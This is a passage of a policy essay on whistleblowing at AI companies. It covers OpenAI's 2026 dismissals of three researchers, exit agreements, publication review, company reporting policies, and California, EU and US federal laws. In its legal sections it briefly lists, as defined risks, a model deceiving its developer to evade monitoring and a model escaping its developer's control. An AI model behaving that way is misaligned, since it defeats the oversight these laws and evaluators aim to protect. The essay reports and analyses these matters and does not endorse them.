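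Someone who makes this judgement often enough will almost certainly get it wrong sometimes, at least in a strict reader's opinion. Suppose an employee sends an outside evaluator 20 messages a day for 60 working days, and a strict manager would object to one message in 200. OpenAI could truthfully describe the resulting six violations as a pattern, or as more than one violation, although the employee was careful in 99.5% of the 1,200 messages. Colleagues who never talk to outsiders would have no violations. To judge the employee fairly, a company would have to consider how serious the mistakes were and how many messages the employee sent.

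The limits on sharing information are harder to see because the field is small. AI safety researchers move between companies and nonprofits, write papers together and become friends. The same person at Redwood could be an authorised reader of one set of records, an outsider on every other subject, and someone an OpenAI researcher has messaged for years. A rule such as "share only what the evaluation requires" is much less clear in a chat that began as gossip than in a meeting with an agenda.

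Companies do need limits, however, because executives will let evaluators in only if they trust that secrets about how the models work won't spread. One real leak through an evaluator could end the arrangement for everyone. If OpenAI had proof that a researcher gave away a model's design over a private app, dismissing that researcher might have preserved METR's access. The case for dismissal is much weaker if the company's main evidence is the setting on the app.

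A company could reduce the risk to these employees fairly easily. It could list in writing what they may discuss and with whom, provide an official channel for the messages, and name someone to answer borderline questions the same day. It could also promise to correct, rather than dismiss, an employee who makes a first mistake in good faith. Recording the channel would also protect employees, because they could prove what they had said.

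The recorded channel has a drawback for whistleblowing, because an engineer who wants to tell METR that managers are hiding a bad test result won't do it where those managers can read the message. Evaluators would also need a confidential way to hear from staff, with an agreement that using it is not misconduct. Without such a channel, worried employees will be drawn to private apps, which are what made OpenAI suspicious in this case.

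### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin reports that they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and asked for answers by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, such a letter does not legally require a reply.

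The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The company could answer no, since it denies firing these three for that reason. The lawmakers would have learned more by asking what happened to employees who mishandled similar information but had not raised concerns.

Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote in their letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings.

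On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring systems had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. An attack is easier to catch when the monitor's designers already know about it, so the real margin might have been smaller. But the result suggests that the two employees had identified a problem the company could have fixed. Their warning seems to have been a specific, early, internal report of the sort a safety-minded employer should want, but managers put the schedule first.

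### METR's access and the staff who remain

In its reply to the researchers on 9 October, OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. But evaluators could keep their access to its offices and systems and still learn less if staff stopped volunteering information. METR would be well placed to notice this, for instance if employees began answering its questions only after checking with a lawyer.

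The claim that the firings frightened colleagues comes mainly from the three researchers, who no longer worked at OpenAI and have an interest in saying so. But they knew the team well, and Forlini describes continuing controversy among staff. Wang also said that colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. If managers were spreading them, staff would have another reason to fear that speaking up would damage their reputations as well as lose them their jobs.

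The learning model described earlier suggests that three dismissals at once can strongly discourage colleagues from reporting concerns, even when they are unsure of the motive. The employee in that example starts with a 10% estimate of the chance of punishment and stops reporting at 15%. Suppose this employee believes that all three researchers had reported concerns and that OpenAI had the same motive in each case, with probability *p* that it was retaliation. The three cases move the employee's average estimate to (1 + 3*p*)/13, which stays below 15% only if *p* is below about 32%, compared with 65% after a single dismissal. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade this employee that the firings were probably not retaliation, whereas after one dismissal the employee might keep reporting even if they thought retaliation was more likely than not.

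The model overestimates the effect on employees who think the three were careless with secrets, because they would learn little from the dismissals about how hotline users are treated. It underestimates the effect on employees who work with evaluators and see their jobs as similar to Korbak's. The first change would probably be in what these employees tell METR, which a count of hotline reports would not capture.

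Despite the dismissals, anonymous sources with inside knowledge gave the researchers' names to The Wall Street Journal within days of the first story. The sources may have been worried colleagues who no longer trusted internal channels, or managers who wanted the company's side told.

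## Exit agreements, publication review and policies for raising concerns

OpenAI says it dismissed three researchers in October 2026 because they broke its written policies. Such policies and agreements can limit criticism long before anyone loses a job, and outsiders rarely see them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to mention it.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

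OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, in the form of units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. Units vest in stages, and employees normally keep the vested ones when they leave, because they have already earned them. The exit agreement put those units at risk:

1. When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter requiring them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. Hasnain quotes the wording from documents that the news site Vox obtained. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days.
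2. By signing, the person promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
3. They also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, according to Vox's first report, which Willison quotes.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested units.

Many severance agreements include a non-disparagement clause, but the employer usually offers something extra in return. OpenAI instead threatened to take back what people had already earned. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer told Vox this was "egregious and unusual". Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a more ordinary offer. He says OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity vested and offered him that equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed.

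Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would develop AI responsibly, and he and his wife decided that being free to say so mattered more than the equity, which he valued at about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of the family's net worth. OpenAI accepted his refusal, but he was able to keep the equity only after the agreement became public.

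Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI, so he could say he thought the company was reckless but not reveal the internal evidence for it. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that current staff also risked losing vested equity, because the contracts they signed on joining let the company take it from anyone fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI has since withdrawn that clause too.

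People who have left an institution are usually freer to complain about it, though Hirschman saw leaving and complaining as alternatives. OpenAI's exit agreement took that freedom away from those who signed. It also barred them from mentioning the agreement, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety outside the company, wondered why so few former employees explained what was wrong when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. He first attributed this to social pressure, but later thought the agreements were a bigger factor.

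Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the agreement but could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, although she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed. Mowshowitz reprints her account in *OpenAI #8*. In her experience, confidentiality agreements, a wish to remain a neutral expert, and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. Her examples of informal power included companies collaborating less eagerly with critics and enforcing confidentiality rules more strictly against them. Barnes wrote this more than two years before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for mishandling information.

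### The reversal and what remained

Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024, days after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units or enforce the clause, and promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork.

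Whether Altman knew that OpenAI could take back equity is still disputed. Vox published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI this power. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day demand. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the signatures as a sign that Altman knew. They show he had the chance to know, but executives sign many long documents without reading every page.

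Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the apology. By that account, someone senior knew of the problem while Kokotajlo was leaving or soon afterwards, and the company acted only when the press found out. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation under his own name.

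OpenAI emailed some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Barnes pointed out that hers could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, noticed that he could now criticise the company but still had to ask permission to mention that it had once forbidden him to. Still, Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone.

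OpenAI kept another kind of leverage. Its units did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only in sales that the company arranged. CNBC found that in at least two of these sales former employees could sell up to $2 million, compared with $10 million for current ones. OpenAI said it would give everyone the same offers and did "not expect to change" that. Employees who can't sell their units may still hesitate to upset the company that controls the sales.

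In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* mentions the request. According to The Washington Post, which saw their letter, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. This is a more serious charge than banning public criticism, because it also concerns reports to the government. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports.

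That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, but had concluded that they conflicted with its mission and was removing them. He also regretted that some agreements had left people unsure whether they could mention the terms.

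In its current safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must let people disclose that the clause exists. This is a stronger commitment than an email about what a company intends to enforce, though Anthropic's board can still change the policy.

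### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks break no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

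- No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff may discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Where an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

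All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only signatory who named a current employer, and he said he had nothing particular to warn about.

In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic but disappointed that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness with very little detail. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton also complained that such letters rarely explain what safe development would look like.

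The signatories answered the first complaint in the letter itself, saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from disclosing more. This is a good explanation, but outsiders can't test it, because the signatories would have to withhold details whether or not they had damning evidence. The second complaint is harder to answer this way, because describing what safe development would require doesn't involve revealing a company's secrets.

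The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it would let safety staff reveal anything they liked. He warned that product teams would stop inviting colleagues to meetings if they might sabotage a launch, and said companies had long tolerated public worry about AI provided nobody leaked. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

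Achiam overstated what the letter asked for, since the signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate internal process first. But under the letter's wording, the person about to leak would often be the one deciding whether the process was adequate. Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought this one went too far. He preferred that people with a grave enough reason break the rules and accept the consequences. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave the most serious disclosures to people who can afford to lose their jobs.

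OpenAI answered that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

### Publication review

A company can also control what researchers publish while they work for it. AI companies usually require researchers to get approval before publishing a paper, and Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw one of hers. Reviewers may need to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. But they can also block an unwelcome finding, and outsiders will seldom notice because the paper never appears and no one is dismissed.

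Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave publishing limits as one of his reasons for leaving the company in October 2024. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics he thought important. He accepted that companies need some constraints and had helped write OpenAI's, but he found that they had become too much.

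When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company, according to Wired. Wired's unnamed sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI could do.

Kwon answered in a memo to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI must take responsibility for the results and build solutions as well as publish research. This is a reasonable view of what OpenAI should do about job losses, but a weaker reason for holding back a study of them, since governments could use the findings even if OpenAI had no remedy to offer.

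Selective approval can mislead people even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's economists finish 20 studies, and ten find mainly benefits while ten find mainly harm. If reviewers approve nine of the favourable studies and five of the others, 64% of the published studies are favourable, compared with 50% of all the studies. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials publicly before they know the results. An AI company could do the same with its economic studies, which would let outsiders see which ones were never published.

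### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over the exit agreement, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish full policies, one of the companies, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

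The comparison below draws on the two published policies and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based largely on the companies' answers to the institute's surveys, and xAI's answers date from 2025.

| Company | Who may report | To whom | Anonymity | Protection for public statements | Outside audit of the reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
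| OpenAI | Employees, interns, agents and contract workers; more groups in the EU | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, a hotline, or any public authority | Yes, and compliance staff can reply | Only in the EU, in limited circumstances | None promised |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners; covers breaches of its safety policy | The officer responsible for that policy, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer | Yes, and investigators can reply | No contract may bar safety criticism; no stated protection for disclosures to the press | External reviews promised, but no certification |
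| Google DeepMind | Employees and the extended workforce | Several internal channels, or outside authorities | No evidence that investigators can reply | Yes, if other channels fail, by its survey answers | None found |
| Meta | Employees and a wide range of others | Internal channels; AI reports will go to its chief AI officer, among others | Planned for AI reports | None found | None found |
| xAI | Employees; no details on others | Internal channels, or government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | No details | None found | None found |

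The Future of Life Institute scored these arrangements on 29 items, using international standards with some additions for AI. Out of 10, Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Eight months earlier, the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta 2.2 and the top three slightly below 5. The institute gives zero where it finds no information, so xAI's score reflects its secrecy at least as much as its rules.

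The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous contact, though OpenAI (2026) states in its policy that the hotline allows this. A full mark would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no such process in the policy. If AIWI is right, correcting both marks would leave OpenAI's average unchanged.

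AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, and found that it at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30, and may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. But these deadlines are part of its procedure for misconduct. For an AI safety concern, compliance staff promise only to notify the person who raised it once the review is over. They may decide that the right people have already considered the issue, and AIWI found no way to appeal.

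OpenAI's policy, dated nine months before the October dismissals, lists "improper system access" and unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as examples of misconduct. These resemble the allegations about the executive's inbox and the Signal chats, so OpenAI did not invent the rules for these dismissals, though it may have enforced them selectively.

OpenAI's policy offers little protection to staff who work with evaluators. It covers reports to outside authorities, but its examples are all government bodies, and the evaluator METR is not one. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety organisations, and gave Anthropic and Google full marks.

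The table's column on public statements combines protection for criticizing a company with protection for disclosing confidential information. Anthropic has given up contracts that forbid safety criticism, so an employee can call the company unprepared without breaking such a contract. But Anthropic doesn't promise not to fire an employee who gives a reporter a confidential test result. OpenAI (2026) explicitly distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid unless the law protects the disclosure. On paper, Google comes closest to the letter's fourth principle, but its promise appears in a survey answer, which is of little use to an employee who can't find it in a policy.

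### What a written policy cannot show

Meta's conduct has differed widely from its policy. Its score more than doubled while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute isn't mainly about AI, but it may discourage Meta employees from raising AI concerns. The institute wrote that Meta's conduct undermined its reasonable scores.

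A company may also be free to ignore its own policy. AIWI warns that employees cannot enforce a promise not to retaliate unless the company makes it binding. Some state laws now require AI companies to run a reporting channel, but a company can comply even if no employees use it.

Data on how companies handle reports would be better evidence than their promises. In *AI Companies*, AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many come from anonymous staff, what happened to the people who made them and whether those people were satisfied. No major AI company regularly publishes such figures, although 54% of about 70 companies in a Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A similar Dutch comparison placed Google among the three worst companies. The Future of Life Institute had ranked Google near the top among AI companies, which suggests either that AI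 companies set a low standard or that Google describes its system in flattering terms.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards collecting this evidence. It promises to monitor its reporting system and to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company has also informally shared figures on the system's use with METR. As with public cases, a low number of reports could mean few problems or little trust in the system.

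Internal channels can be risky even when a company means well. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, but that people who did so made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures probably describe different populations. If they described the same one, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the regulator. But an employer would struggle to punish someone whose name the SEC keeps secret, so the difference is stronger evidence of the value of confidentiality than of hostility to internal reports.

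Staff may hesitate to learn how the internal whistleblowing system works. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on it. A company could fix that by training everyone. Of the five companies, only Meta appears to do so.

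## What the law protects, tested on the cases

An employee can sue under a statute even if the company's own whistleblowing policy is unenforceable. The outcome depends on who spoke, what they revealed and whom they told, and each law has different rules on these points. California and the European Union (EU) have laws that now apply to AI companies, and a bill in the US Congress would add a federal one. All of them give the most protection to an employee who reports a breach of the law to a manager or an official. They give much less to someone like Jacob Coxon, who warned the public about companies without accusing them of breaking any law.

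### California's rules for safety staff

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its requirements apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model injuring someone after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The rules protect only people whose job is to deal with these risks, while safety researchers elsewhere worry that the law won't protect them because raising concerns is their job. SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining, or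 an engineer who comes across an alarming test result while repairing a server. It doesn't mention contractors.

A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

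- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread across many incidents. If a chatbot encouraged 200 teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, each case would be a separate incident, far below the threshold. The rule on catastrophic danger would also exclude Shane Jones's complaint about violent images and Ryan Beiermeister's about sexual conversations.

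The law protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, private evaluators or the public.

Reporting a violation of SB 53 can be much easier than showing a catastrophic danger. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to test a model for hacking ability before release and then skips the test, an employee can report a breach of state law without arguing that anyone might die. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

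This arrangement is weak because the company writes the framework, and a company that promises less gives its employees less to report. The framework must cover certain topics but can be vague about them, and the company can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. They must give each employee who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the actions they have taken. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. OpenAI's own policy promises less than this for AI safety concerns.

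If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief during the case must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed.

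In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but was disappointed with the law overall.

### California's older statute

Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can still use California's general whistleblower law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a breach of a law or regulation. They can tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or they can testify before a public body. They are protected even if reporting is part of their job.

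SB 53 leaves these rights intact, so any employee, not just safety staff, can report that a company broke its published safety framework. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters mostly when a danger involves no violation of the law.

The older statute also forbids employers from retaliating because they believe an employee *may* disclose something. That could help Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him just before he was to present his complaints to its leaders. He was dismissed in September 2025, too early for SB 53 to apply. Under the older statute, he would have to show that he reasonably suspected a breach of the law. That would be easier for his warnings about discrimination than for those about misinformation, because most misinformation is legal.

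The statute has two important limits. It doesn't stop employers from acting against employees who break trade secret rules, an exception that SB 53's whistleblower rules don't contain. The penalty it adds to other remedies is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is too little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects many more people. Member states must cover employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of their connection to the whistleblower.

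The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the EU laws the directive covers. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, even if it isn't strictly unlawful. The person can also report a reasonable suspicion about a breach that is very likely to happen.

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models the same day. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks that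 providers of the most advanced models must address.

An employee in Paris who thinks a company is neglecting that risk can therefore report a suspected breach of the law. In most of the United States, a colleague could raise the same evidence only as an opinion about safety. But the directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries may be late in applying it to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

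The directive protects someone who goes public if at least one of these conditions holds:

- They told an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
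- They have reasonable grounds to believe that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

An internal report alone doesn't satisfy the first condition, however long the employer ignores it. Jones had reported his concerns only to Microsoft and OpenAI when he posted his letter about DALL-E 3. If the directive had applied to him, he would have had to show an imminent danger or explain why going to an authority would have been pointless or risky.

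People who meet the conditions get strong protection. They aren't liable for revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach, though the rules on classified information still apply. No contract can waive their rights. In court they need only show that they made the report and suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that its action was justified.

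The AI Office also runs a reporting tool for people who work with companies it supervises. They can submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. A researcher in San Francisco could send it a report, but the AI Office couldn't get them their job back if they were fired, and it isn't one of the two authorities named in SB 53.

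The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the protection in Article 87 and its August starting date unchanged. But it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so ignoring those duties does not yet count as a breach.

The amendment also gave insiders new things to report. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. An employee in the EU who reported that a product lacked those safeguards might now be protected. The amendment also extended the AI Office's responsibilities to most products whose maker built the underlying model, so more insiders can use the Office's tool.

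### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no 50-casualty threshold. Reports could go to managers, colleagues with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress.

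Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for losses such as legal costs.

Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $400,000 a year. She is out of work for six months, then finds a job that pays $300,000, and wins her case two years after the dismissal. She lost $200,000 in the first six months and $150,000 over the next 18, so double back pay would come to $700,000. That may be less than the equity she lost. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million, and it's unclear how a court would treat shares in a private company.

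Under the bill, nobody can sign away its protections or be forced into private arbitration before using them, so an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms couldn't remove these rights. A company could still include such a clause, though, and employees who don't know it is void may obey it. AIWI wants the bill to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule does for reports to that agency. The bill also wouldn't invalidate a promise not to criticise the company in public, which is what Kokotajlo refused to sign.

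The bill has made little visible progress. Six senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass it that June. A year after its introduction, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed the introduction as the latest action. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* was still calling on Congress to widen the bill. It appears to be pending in December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

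Congress could also weaken the protection that already exists. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Its whistleblower rules might survive if the bill's wording treated them as employment law rather than AI law.

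### Four situations

The table shows how each law would treat four things that insiders have done, assuming that the person works where the law applies and reveals no classified information.

| What the insider does | SB 53 | California's general statute | EU directive | S. 1792, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns and warns the public in a thread | No | No | Only if the thread reveals a breach and meets a condition for going public | No |
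| Signs an open letter | No | No | Same as for a thread | No |
| Tells a private evaluator about a hazard | No | No | Probably not, unless the company uses the evaluator as its reporting channel | Probably not |
| Complains internally and is then dismissed | Yes, for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, if they reasonably suspected a breach of the law | Yes, if they reasonably suspected a breach of the AI Act or another covered law | Yes, even if the danger breaks no law |

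Coxon's resignation thread would be legally unprotected almost everywhere, partly because he addressed the public. He also told a reporter that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he had no breach to reveal. The lack of protection did him little harm because he had already quit and could no longer be fired. Former employees mostly need protection from lawsuits, lost equity and blacklisting.

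The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were more exposed, since they still worked for the companies. Their letter described a general danger and accused no employer, so no whistleblower law in the table covered it. Their protection came mostly from their number and from the executives who had also signed. If one of them had written to a senator about a specific, serious danger at their own company, S. 1792 would have covered that.

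A covered employee in California is protected when describing a dangerous test result to a federal agency, but not when describing it to an evaluator such as METR, even if the company has invited METR in to look for such results. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would therefore probably have a better legal case based on what they had told their managers than on anything they had told evaluators. If they had warned a manager that OpenAI was breaking a commitment in its published framework, for example, California law may well protect that warning.

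The EU directive offers a possible solution by letting a company hire an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a company gave METR that role, a report to METR about a breach would count as an internal report. American lawmakers could get a similar result by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients.

The law is most useful to employees who are dismissed after complaining internally, and it has improved since some of the best-known cases. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo warning about weak security, but California had no AI law at the time that the company could have violated. A large developer's framework must now cover the security of unreleased models, so an employee who reported that the company was ignoring that part would be reporting a violation. Aschenbrenner's memo also closely fits S. 1792's category of security weaknesses.

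Even with good legal protection, an employer's motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether OpenAI's dismissal of Beiermeister was retaliation, and argue that this uncertainty is itself a message to the remaining staff. A lawsuit could at least give her lawyers access to internal records. But her objection to adult mode was mainly a disagreement about a lawful product, so under current American law she might lose before anyone examined OpenAI's motive.

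### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect reports of illegal conduct, partly because a judge can compare what happened with a written rule. Few written rules yet exist for training a powerful model safely. For this reason, the National Whistleblower Center, which supports S. 1792, considers the bill's "danger" category especially significant. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would need only good faith, not proof that anyone had broken the law.

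But a judge would still have to decide which dangers count. Both SB 53 and S. 1792 require the danger to be specific and substantial. Evan Hubinger warned of extinction, which is about as substantial as a danger can be, but his estimate isn't specific to anything his employer did. A failed safety test on one model is specific but may suggest only a small risk.

Suppose an engineer concludes that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The incident would far exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, which applies to the size of the incident rather than the expected number of deaths. But the engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that a 1% chance is "material", and SB 53 doesn't give a minimum probability. The engineer has to guess what a court would think, and a cautious one may not report the risk.

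### Wider protection and its price

This uncertainty is a good argument for wider and simpler protection. Suppose a Californian employee estimates a 60% chance that a court would call them a covered employee, a 60% chance that it would find the danger serious enough, and a 70% chance that they could show their report contributed to their dismissal. If these chances are independent, they would have only about a 25% chance of being protected. Covering everyone who works for the company would raise that to 42%.

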